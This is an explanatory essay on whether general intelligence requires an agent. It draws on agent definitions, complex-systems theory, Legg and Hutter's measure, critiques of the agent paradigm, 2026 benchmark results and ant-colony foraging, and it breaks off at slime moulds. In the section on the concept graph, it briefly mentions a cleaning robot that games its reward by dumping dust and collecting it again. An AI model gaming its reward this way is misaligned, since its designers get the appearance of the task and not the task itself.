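# Complex systems and biology as models for general intelligence that is not an agent

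## What would it mean for an intelligence not to be an agent?

General intelligence is the ability to solve many different kinds of problem, including kinds new to the solver. Most research in artificial intelligence (AI) treats whatever has this ability as an agent: a bounded system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A person is the obvious model. But living systems also solve problems in ways that look little like a person's. Ant colonies find short routes to food, slime moulds grow efficient networks between scattered food sources without a nervous system, and immune systems learn to recognise germs new to the body. No single part directs the rest in any of these systems. Some researchers in biology and in complex systems science (the study of wholes whose behaviour depends on the interactions of many parts) conclude that general intelligence need not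 take the form of an agent, and they propose to build AI on the principles of colonies and tissues.

Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "agent" means, and the word is loose even in the textbooks.

### The textbook agent and the thermostat

The usual definition of an agent comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is what the agent perceives at a given moment. The agent function maps every possible sequence of percepts to an action, so it describes the agent's behavior more or less completely. A performance measure rates that behavior by scoring the sequence of states the environment passes through. For each percept sequence, a rational agent picks the action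 with the highest expected score, given the evidence so far and any built-in knowledge.

Russell and Norvig's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its only rule is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. They claim the machine is rational if the performance measure awards a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps and dirt never comes back, because no other agent could expect a higher score. If the measure also subtracts a point for every movement, the same machine does badly, because it keeps moving back and forth over a clean floor. The performance measure belongs to the designer, and the machine contains no statement of it, so a textbook agent need not have a goal that anyone could find by inspecting its insides.

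A thermostat fits this definition. It has a sensor for temperature and an actuator that switches the heater, and its performance can be measured by, for example, the time the room spends near 20 degrees. Roli's lecture slides *Intelligent agents*, adapted from the book, list thermostats next to humans and robots. But a pocket calculator fits too, with "2 + 2 =" as its percept and the display of "4" as its action. Russell and Norvig raise this case themselves and reply that describing a calculator this way hardly helps anyone understand it. They present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

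In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) observed that every computer program is an agent if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output. They proposed a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and stops, and the salaries it prints do not normally alter its next input. The thermostat still qualifies, since it warms the room whose temperature it reads next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result on the grounds that any definition will give odd results in borderline cases.

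A stricter definition may never settle whether a system is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions that earlier writers had set for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in light of them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame. One observer may draw a thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall, while another may include the heater. Goals are even harder to pin down, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

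The problem with goals has a mathematical counterpart in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action then earns the same reward. Behaviour alone therefore does not determine the goal, and the observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that predict behaviour well.

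Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof to later work. Their argument also allows for some frames to be better than others. For example, saying that a working thermostat "keeps the room at 20 degrees" helps us predict what it will do when somebody opens a window, but saying that a rolling rock "aims to reach the bottom of the hill" adds nothing to the explanation from gravity.

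### Order without a leader

A worn path across a park lawn can illustrate nearly all of the vocabulary for intelligence that is not an agent. Suppose a café opens at one corner of the park. A few people cut across the grass to reach it and flatten a strip, which later walkers prefer to the long grass beside it. After some weeks, a bare path runs to the café door. If the café closes and a new gate opens elsewhere, the old path grows over and a new one forms to the gate.

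The lawn and its walkers form a complex adaptive system, which is a set of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour changes in response to experience. Each walker follows a local rule, a rule for responding to what they can sense nearby (here, "take the flattest grass that leads roughly the right way"). Control is distributed, meaning that it is spread over many parts, each acting on local information. The path forms through self-organisation, in which interactions among the parts create order without an outside plan or a leader. Gershenson (2024), in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives flocks, swarms and crowds as natural examples. The walkers also coordinate through the marks they leave in the grass, without needing to meet. Biologists call this kind of coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy, and the scent trails of ants are another example.

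A whole shows emergence when it has patterns or abilities that none of its parts has alone, as when many walkers together make a path. Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. In weak emergence, the pattern follows entirely from the parts and their interactions, even if the only way to discover it is to work through those interactions step by step. A simulation of the walkers, for example, would produce the path. Gershenson stresses that there may be no quicker way to find the pattern, because interactions can produce information that was absent from the starting conditions.

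Strong emergence usually implies downward causation, in which a property of the whole affects the parts in ways that the parts and their interactions cannot explain. A path worn through grass, for example, seems to steer the people who walk on it, but a sceptic will answer that each walker responds only to the blades of grass in front of them, and that "the path" is a summary of those blades. According to Gershenson, nobody has yet found a formalism that properly describes downward causation, and some scientists deny that it exists. He thinks that in practice people need descriptions at every scale either way. The case for intelligence without an agent does not depend on strong emergence, because a colony that solves a problem no ant in it could solve has achieved just as much if a simulation of the ants would reproduce the solution.

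### Three things "not an agent" can mean

People who call a system "not an agent" may mean any of three things. The first is that it has no central controller, a part that gathers the information and issues the orders. The second is that it contains no representation of a goal, such as a setting, instruction or score that stands for the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about. The third is that it has no clear boundary, so any line between it and its surroundings is arbitrary. These claims are independent, as four familiar systems show.

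| System | Central controller? | Represented goal? | Clear boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, in the classical kind | By convention |
| Ant colony | No | None for the colony as a whole | Yes for membership, no for place |
| Market | No | Only the traders' own | No |

A thermostat counts as an agent by all three criteria if we consider only the box on the wall. Its switch makes the decisions, and the setting on its dial represents the goal.

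A classical chess program, such as IBM's Deep Blue, has a search procedure that picks the move and a formula that scores how promising each position is. It is less clear where the program begins and ends, because the same program could run on a thousand machines at once, and only convention settles whether a stored library of openings is part of it or a separate resource it uses. If engineers replaced the search with a neural network trained to go straight from a position to a move, it would also be unclear whether the program had a goal. The engineers would know that they had trained the network on good moves, but they would have to investigate whether anything inside it represents winning.

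In an ant colony, the queen lays eggs but gives no orders. Workers follow and lay scent trails, and biologists need not suppose that any of them stores a target for the colony's total food supply. Ants tell nestmates from strangers by smell, so the colony's membership is fairly sharp, but it is harder to say where the colony ends in space. The scent trail lies on the ground, outside every ant's body, and the colony could not forage in the same way without it. Abel and colleagues cite a similar puzzle from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.

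A system can consist entirely of agents without being an agent itself. A market, for example, lacks all three features. In an open market for wheat, no official sets the price. Traders have goals, but none of them is trying to balance supply and demand. Traders come and go by the hour, and one firm may deal in dozens of markets on the same day.

Of the three claims, the absence of a controller is the easiest to establish and proves the least. None of the definitions above requires a central controller, and Franklin and Graesser treat central and distributed control as two varieties of agent. One of their examples is Sumpy, a program that tidies a computer's files. It consists of four smaller programs that wander through the directories, compress files, make backups and put Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. These programs barely communicate, yet Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy as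 both an agent and a society of agents. An ant colony could likewise have no leader and still be an agent.

We learn more about how a system works from the absence of a represented goal, but this does not rule out agency under the textbook definition either, since the vacuum cleaner represents no goal and still counts as an agent. If the boundary claim is right, there is nothing to attach sensors and actuators to. Much discussion of intelligence without agents is thus about internal organisation, and a system can lack the organisation of an agent while behaving, from outside, as if it were pursuing something. Researchers have devised formal tests for whether a system behaves this way.

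### Two accounts of general intelligence

The two definitions of intelligence that matter most for this debate both include a goal. This makes it harder to define intelligence without agency, as one might hope to do if agency is a matter of degree and viewpoint.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, adopt a sentence attributed to the psychologist William James: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." They read it as describing flexible problem-solving. In their example, a thirsty person can open the refrigerator, ask a waiter, drink from a river or, if stranded on a desert island, light a fire to attract a passing ship. A thermostat has a fixed goal but very few means of achieving it. If somebody blocks the radiator, it can only keep the heating on.

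For Pezzulo and Levin, a goal can be simply a preferred state towards which a system moves, even if the system is unaware of it, and they apply the word to single cells. They also add a condition to James's, that an intelligent system should be able to take on entirely new problems and goals as its circumstances change, as well as find new routes to old goals. Without a condition like this, the definition covers flexibility but not generality. A chess program would satisfy it because it has countless ways of reaching checkmate, even though it can do nothing else.

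Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, put generality at the centre and turn it into a number. Having collected definitions from psychologists, they boiled them down to one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent's policy, the rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, $\mu$, takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The large sigma means adding up the results over all the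 environments, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the final score.

Legg and Hutter preferred to limit the total reward an environment can give rather than discount later rewards, which is the usual way to keep an endless sum finite. Discounting fixes how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the horizon is about 20 steps. However long the horizon is, some tasks will need a longer one.

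The remaining term, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, is the weight of each environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so every extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about 1 in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They reason that an agent that expects simple regularities should do well on average.

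Deep Blue scores very low because it gets a high reward in only one environment, chess, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. The learner takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. It ranks higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments. It still misses some very easy ones, such as a reward that comes only when an action differs from the one before, unless its table also covers its previous actions.

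The result depends heavily on the weights, and not everyone accepts them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Legg and Hutter concede that no program can compute $K$ exactly, so any real test can only approximate the measure.

The formula scores a policy, $\pi$, which matters for the question of non-agents. Before anyone can apply the formula to an ant colony, they must decide where the colony ends, which of its movements count as its actions, and what counts as its reward. It is hard to see how they would begin to do this for a market. The formula thus assumes an agent, so a high score cannot be evidence that intelligence requires one. It assumes fairly little about that agent, though. Legg and Hutter place no limits on a system's inner workings, so a colony without a leader or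 a stored goal could in principle score as well as anything else, once somebody had drawn the boundary.

Legg and Hutter also give a reason for including a goal in their definition. They grant that a system with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That doesn't seem to follow, because people observe and use the output of a weather model even though the objectives are theirs and not the model's. Legg and Hutter could reply that accurate forecasting is the model's goal and the forecasters supply the reward. But then "goal" means a standard that someone applies from outside, like the points for the vacuum cleaner, and a critic of the agent model has little reason to object to goals of that kind.

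### Minds unlike the human one

Critics of the agent model often add that general intelligence could be "non-anthropomorphic", a term Gardner and Baulin (2025) use in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* for the forms they hope to see. On this view, a human-like mind, with one body, one point of view and a set of desires, is one of many possible designs.

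Legg and Hutter share much of this outlook. They wanted a definition of intelligence that wasn't tied to particular senses, goals or hardware, and they saw in animal research how easily human testers go wrong. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that relies on sight will underrate them. But a standard can also be too broad to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

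A mind can be unlike ours and still be an agent. Deep Blue examined positions by brute-force search, which no human player does, but it had a controller, a goal and an opponent to beat. So someone can expect machine intelligence to be alien and also expect it to pursue goals from a single centre. The claim that it would not be an agent needs a separate argument.

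## Why do some researchers want to give up the agent as a model?

Gardner and Baulin argued in September 2025 that AI researchers took their idea of an agent from everyday thinking about people, and that this idea may be steering the field away from better designs. Both work at the Active Inference Institute, and one of the main theories they criticize is active inference, which describes how agents perceive and act.

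### From a vague word to a limiting one

The first reason these researchers give is that "agent" has no agreed definition. Its meaning varies with the discipline and the purpose, and some formal definitions include soap bubbles as well as thermostats. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes two definitions that differ on whether an agent must have goals. In 2004, Floridi and Sanders defined an agent as a system that interacts with its environment, runs without direct outside control and learns from past interactions. A 2009 definition of minimal agency leaves out learning but requires the system to be distinct from its surroundings, start interactions itself and follow goals or norms. A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections is plausibly an agent under the first definition but not the second.

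Gardner and Baulin add that many of an agent's defining properties are hard to measure. An engineer can count the tasks a program completes but has no agreed way to measure how much autonomy or intention it has. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the concept hinders research. Biologists, for example, have catalogued well over a million species during decades of disagreement about what a species is.

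Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Some researchers built it directly into software by designing programs around beliefs, desires and intentions. Gardner and Baulin also find subtler borrowings, such as the assumption that an agent maximises some measure of value or that it needs a symbolic model of the world to deliberate. These assumptions often come from theories of human choice, and they can be wrong even about people. In some formal theories, for example, an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so anyone who learned the rules of chess would at once know how to play perfectly.

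Finally, Gardner and Baulin argue that talk of beliefs and goals adds nothing to the mathematics of a neural network. A network transforms large arrays of numbers called tensors, and calling some of those numbers "beliefs" doesn't make the calculation more precise. Their main example is active inference, which holds that living things perceive and act to keep surprise low. An engineer who uses it has to write beliefs and preferences into the system's model as prior probabilities. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, doesn't require them. Under certain assumptions, active inference is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, but they report that active inference can take more computation.

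That comparison supports dropping some vocabulary, but not the agent. Reinforcement learning still has a policy that earns rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The general argument is also weaker than it seems, because talk of goals can help people predict a system, such as a thermostat, even if it adds nothing to the mathematics. And if "belief" is only a label that people attach to arrays of numbers, so is "world model", which Gardner and Baulin want to keep.

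Gardner and Baulin apply the same reasoning to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. An LLM becomes an "AI agent" when engineers let it use tools and feed the results back to it, so it can work through a task in steps. They call this an agentic facade. They agree with critics who say that these systems have no goals apart from their prompts and imitate planning using patterns in their training data. Even if the critics are right, the facade isn't necessarily bad engineering.

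### Agentic, agential and non-agentic

Gardner and Baulin divide systems into agentic, agential and non-agentic. Agentic systems are AI systems that seem to pursue goals on their own, such as LLMs with tools. Agential systems are fully autonomous and produce and maintain themselves, and arguably only living organisms currently qualify. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A living system continually produces the parts and boundary that keep it in existence, as a cell does when it makes the membrane that holds it together. Non-agentic systems, such as pocket calculators, are tools that follow instructions or fixed procedures without seeming to be agents.

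How agentic a system is depends partly on the observer, so a company could make its chatbot somewhat less agentic by giving it a duller interface.

"Agential" has a different problem, which is that its meaning changes during the paper. Gardner and Baulin later use it for a perspective that looks for intelligence in the joint behaviour of many parts, and in their literature survey they describe agential systems as ones in which intelligence is emergent and distributed. A swarm of a thousand simple robots could be agential in this later sense, but it would be agential in the original sense only if the robots also built and repaired one another.

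The meaning of "agential" matters because Gardner and Baulin recommend that engineers try to build agential systems. If the word means self-producing, they are recommending artificial life with goals of its own, which would be more of an agent than any current AI. If it means distributed, they are recommending spreading control over many parts, but a system built that way can still be an agent, as Franklin and Graesser's file-tidying program was. Gardner and Baulin ask whether agential systems are a new paradigm or only larger multi-agent systems, and leave the question open.

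These researchers propose studying the dynamics of whole self-organising systems instead of agents. They also want more work on world models (internal representations of how the surroundings behave) and on materials whose physical properties do part of the computing. One of their examples of a world model is the Discovery Engine, which Baulin helped to develop. It turns the papers of a scientific field into a large tensor in which software can look for gaps and new hypotheses. They describe this software as a set of AI agents.

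### A graph of 98 concepts

Gardner and Baulin take their quantitative evidence from their own literature review, and they do not report an experiment in which a design of this kind beat an agent at the same task. They turned the review into a graph of 98 concepts in six categories, such as methods, applications and critiques, and linked two concepts if the literature explicitly connects them. They then ranked the concepts by PageRank, a method devised for web pages. A concept scores highly if many others link to it, and links from high-scoring concepts count for more.

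In Gardner and Baulin's analysis of the literature, LLM-based agents were a central category. "Anthropocentrism in AI", the complaint that researchers define intelligence in human terms, also ranked high and was linked to many categories. Gardner and Baulin divided the literature into three periods (before 2015, 2015 to 2021, and since 2022) and found that critiques remained one of the two most influential categories. They conclude that the agent paradigm is in a structural crisis.

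The graph can't support that conclusion because it shows what authors discuss, and a design may attract many critics while working better than its rivals. Gardner and Baulin also gathered the papers for an article that questions the agent as a model, so critiques were likely to be prominent. "Agential systems", a term they are promoting, ranks among the most influential concepts. They processed the literature with the Discovery Engine and describe no independent sample to check their results against.

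Another part of the analysis counts the neighbours that unconnected concepts share, to find links that nobody has made yet. The highest count, 52, was between methods and critiques. Gardner and Baulin suggest that this gap could be filled by, for example, designing rewards that a robot cannot game. A robot that earns points for the dust it collects may dump the dust and collect it again, so scoring the cleanliness of the whole room would be better. This is sensible advice for people who build agents, but it is not a reason to give up the agent as a model.

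Gardner and Baulin concede that agent models are still useful for designing how people interact with AI, and in well-defined domains. They cite Chesterton's fence, the maxim that one should not remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up, to warn against abandoning agent designs before anyone has thoroughly tested the alternatives. They also accept that it is hard to say where an agential system ends or to measure its emergent properties, and that such a system might be harder to explain and control. They conclude only that general intelligence may arise from such systems, and that relying too heavily on one metaphor may hold research back.

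### Intelligence before there is an agent

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) had made a more specific objection ten years earlier in *Open Ended Intelligence*. They argued that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment, an environment whose possible behaviour is already settled, and an agent that has a goal and some capacity to learn. They think that intelligence is already at work in the processes that produce these things, and that general intelligence begins with forming or identifying a problem, well before anyone solves it.

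Giving the agent a universal goal that includes every other goal would not help, because any action that furthered some of those goals would set back others, and the agent would have no basis for choosing. Legg and Hutter could reply that their agent needs no universal goal, because it learns what counts as success in each environment from the rewards there. But somebody still has to specify the rewards, and Weinbaum and Veitas ask where such standards come from.

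Weinbaum and Veitas's answer is a process of self-organisation. It starts with a large population of elements that affect one another more or less at random. By chance, some of them affect each other more often than they affect the rest. If elements that already act together become more likely to interact again, much as connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells fire together, the cluster becomes more distinct and acquires a boundary. Some clusters reach what Weinbaum and Veitas call operational closure, in which every process in the group depends on others in the group and supports others in turn. Such a group can maintain itself, and events can be good or bad for it. On this account, boundaries, goals and agents are all results of the process, which they call "open-ended intelligence".

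Weinbaum and Veitas propose a way to detect the boundaries, using a measure from neuroscience. For a group $X$ within a population $P$,

$$I(X) = \sum_i H(x_i) - H(X), \qquad CI(X) = \frac{I(X)}{MI(X,\, P - X)}$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a state, in bits. $I(X)$ is the group's integration, the sum of the uncertainties about its individual members minus the uncertainty about the group as a whole. $MI$ is mutual information, here how much knowing the group's state reduces uncertainty about the rest of the population. The cluster index, $CI$, is therefore high when the group's members depend on each other much more than on the rest of the population.

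If two lamps flash at random but always together, each lamp has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, because anyone who sees one lamp knows the state of the other. The pair's integration is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the pair shares only 0.1 bits with all the other lamps, its index is 1 / 0.1 = 10, and it stands out as a unit. An index of 1 or less would mean the pair was not a distinct unit.

Two lamps that always flash together are integrated but hardly intelligent, so Weinbaum and Veitas add a second quantity, operational complexity, which measures the variety of a system's behaviour. They propose that intelligence is some function of integration and complexity, but they don't specify the function. Their account of complexity is inconsistent. They say that complexity is highest when the elements behave independently, but their formula adds up the information that parts of the population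 share with the rest, which is zero for independent elements.

Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that they lack an adequate measure of open-ended intelligence and leave a simulation of it to future research. They also grant that it may be hard to use, since nobody can foresee what the process will produce. The concept is also too broad to help an engineer choose between two designs. They regard evolution as the prime example of general intelligence, but they also attribute a limited intelligence to rivers and stars.

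Their objection is still stronger than the complaint about vocabulary, because they identify something the usual definition leaves out. But it is not an argument for intelligence without agents, since they present their theory as a complement to the usual one, and the process they describe produces agents. Others who take living things as their model keep goals at every stage. Pezzulo and Levin, for example, attribute goals to single cells.

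### What AI agents have done since

Gardner and Baulin saw a reason to re-examine the agent as a model in the fact that artificial general intelligence had still not been built. That reason weakens if AI agents keep getting better at long and unfamiliar tasks, and two sets of results from 2026 bear on whether they do.

One comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts an AI agent using the model will succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, inside software that lets it act as an agent. METR then fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer.

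In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but the collection soon proved too easy. In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

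In November, METR released an update with tasks that take people much longer, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes the estimate for Astra to the news site The Information.

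Models performed much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, connects this to training. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply when success isn't clearly defined.

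Even for research tasks in computing, the horizons may overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. He writes that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at an 80 per cent success rate, still grew between June and October, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

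The other results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. An AI agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. With an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

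These scores depend heavily on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol gained from retained reasoning and condensed conversations. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize also cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world, and that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

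Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent model has reached its limit. ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models and invented its own shorthand for their rules. Astra built these world models while playing as an agent, so researchers don't have to give up agents to get world models.

This evidence gives Weinbaum and Veitas somewhat more support. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal, which is partway to identifying a problem, but the game's designer has already fixed that goal. METR asked models for new tests of AI, which is closer to asking them to form a problem of their own, and the models failed. Their failure fits the view that agents trained on given goals are weak at finding new ones, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that developers have trained models mostly on work a computer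 can check.

A defender of Gardner and Baulin can reply that success on such tasks doesn't show that the agent is the only or best route to general intelligence. METR runs its models as agents, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a challenge for AI agents, so neither set of results shows how a colony-like system would have done. Agent designs have also received a lot of funding, and a rival with the same support might have progressed further. The defender could add that Astra's abilities lie in its trained network and that the agent is only a wrapper around it. Changing the harness raised the same model's score by 37 points, so the wrapper clearly matters, but the adapter improved the handling of memory, which has little to do with folk psychology.

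This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that the alternative is still possible. To show that the agent model is holding AI back, its critics would need a distributed system that does better on the same tasks with similar resources. Gardner and Baulin do not point to one. The examples that they and Weinbaum and Veitas use most are living systems.

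## How do ant colonies, slime moulds and immune systems solve problems?

An ant colony, a slime mould, an immune system and a swarm of honeybees can each settle on a good option even though no single part has compared the options. Biologists understand fairly well how this happens. Each part responds to what it senses nearby, and its response changes what other parts sense and do. This feedback strengthens whatever is working, so each system also needs a way to weaken the alternatives and to stop.

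### Ants on a forked bridge

*Complex systems* (Mitchell, 2006) describes how many species of ant forage by laying scent trails. Foragers leave the nest in random directions. An ant that finds food lays a trail of pheromone, a chemical that other ants can smell, as it walks home. Ants that come across the trail are likely to follow it, and a stronger trail attracts more of them. If they find food, they add to the trail on their way back. Once the food runs out, ants stop adding to the trail and it fades.

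An ant trail, like a path worn across a park lawn, is an example of stigmergy. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build. A termite that meets a half-built pillar adds its pellet of mud there, so one termite's work prompts another to continue it. An ant trail has the further advantage that its strength reflects the recent experience of hundreds of ants, which is more than any one ant could remember.

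In the late 1980s, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues tested how far trail-laying alone could explain a colony's choices. They connected a nest of Argentine ants to another area by a bridge that split into two branches and then rejoined. When the branches were equally long, the ants used both at first, but later most of them used the same one. The branch they settled on varied from trial to trial.

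Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, described the choice with a formula. If ants have left $A$ marks on one branch and $B$ marks on the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first branch is

$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}$$

$k$ represents the attraction of an unmarked branch. If $k$ is large, the ants' choice stays close to random until there are many marks. $n$ sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference between the branches. Values of about $k = 20$ and $n = 2$ fit the behaviour of Argentine ants.

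With 15 marks against 5, the chance of taking the leading branch is 35² / (35² + 25²), or 66 per cent. With 60 marks against 20, it is 80² / (80² + 40²), or 80 per cent. The leading branch has 75 per cent of the marks in both cases, but its share will tend to fall in the first, where it attracts less than 75 per cent of the next ants, and rise in the second, where it attracts more. If every ant leaves one mark and the marks don't fade, a small lead in share tends to shrink while there are fewer than 40 marks in total and grow once there are more. The colony therefore samples both branches for a while and then commits to one, although no ant counts the marks. If $n$ were 1, the leading branch could never attract a larger share of ants than its share of marks, and the colony would go on using both.

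Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, used branches of different lengths. When one branch was twice as long as the other, the colony usually ended up on the short one. The ants did not have to measure anything. Those that happened to take the short branch reached the far side first, when the far end of the long branch had no scent on it yet. They tended to go back the way they had come, which added more marks to the short branch while the other ants were still on their way out. (The same feedback can keep a colony on a long branch if the experimenters open the short one later.)

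The formula describes what a colony does. A single ant may follow a different rule, and a colony can make a sharp choice even if none of its ants has a sharp preference. *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants* reports that an ant turns in response to the scent within about a centimetre in front of her. The size of her turn depends on the difference between the amounts on her left and right, divided by their sum. Under this rule, 15 scent marks on one side and 5 on the other would have the same effect as 60 and 20, because both give one half. Although this rule seems to contradict Deneubourg's formula, simulated ants that followed it still formed trails, and a curve like Deneubourg's appears once the ants make random errors in direction.

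### Contacts at the nest entrance

Trails work well for food that comes in heaps, such as a picnic, but desert seeds are scattered, so finding one doesn't suggest that another is nearby. The biologist Deborah Gordon has followed a population of about 300 colonies of seed-eating harvester ants in Arizona since 1985. In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, she explains that these ants regulate their foraging by touch.

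A forager waits in the nest until she has met enough ants coming back with food. She recognises them by touching them with her antennae and smelling their oily coating, which differs according to an ant's job. Each forager stays out until she finds a seed, so ants come back more often when there is more food. If 60 ants are out and each needs 10 minutes to find a seed, 6 come back every minute. If each needs 30 minutes, only 2 come back every minute, so fewer of the waiting ants go out and foraging dies down without a signal to stop.

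Gordon and Michael Greene tested the role of smell by coating small glass beads with extracts from ants that did particular jobs and putting the beads into nests. They could change a colony's behaviour by changing how often its ants met the beads. The contacts carry no information about direction. In the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Where ant colonies keep their brains*, Gordon notes that an ant returning from one direction can prompt another to leave in a different one. This makes sense because wind and rain uncover seeds everywhere at once. She compares the waiting ant to a neuron, which fires when other neurons stimulate it often enough.

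This rule doesn't always bring in the most food. Harvester ants lose water while they search, and some colonies send out few foragers on hot, dry days. Gordon and her colleagues used DNA from about 250 colonies to identify parent colonies and their offspring. The colonies with offspring tended to cut back on such days, while some that foraged steadily had none. Offspring colonies also resembled their parents in when they cut back. Natural selection can therefore tune the rule to increase the number of daughter colonies without any ant needing to represent that number.

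Other ants use contacts differently. Turtle ants in the Mexican forest keep moving along their trails unless something stops them, such as meeting an ant of another species, whereas a harvester ant stays in the nest unless something sends her out. Gordon relates this difference to habitat, since a trip uses up few of an ant's resources in humid forest and many in the desert. The rate of contact also doesn't always matter. In *Naïve ants reach a food source quicker when encountering returning ants*, black garden ants reached food sooner when all the nestmates they met were coming back from it, but the number of contacts had no significant effect. That experiment timed ants already on the trail, so it doesn't contradict Gordon's account of what makes an ant leave the nest.

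### Slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as a single yellow cell with many nuclei. The cell can spread over an area larger than a dinner plate and contains a network of tubes. The tube walls contract rhythmically, pushing fluid back and forth, and the rhythm speeds up near food. *Decision-making without a brain* suggests that these oscillations perform some functions of a nervous system by carrying information through the cell and letting its regions affect one another.

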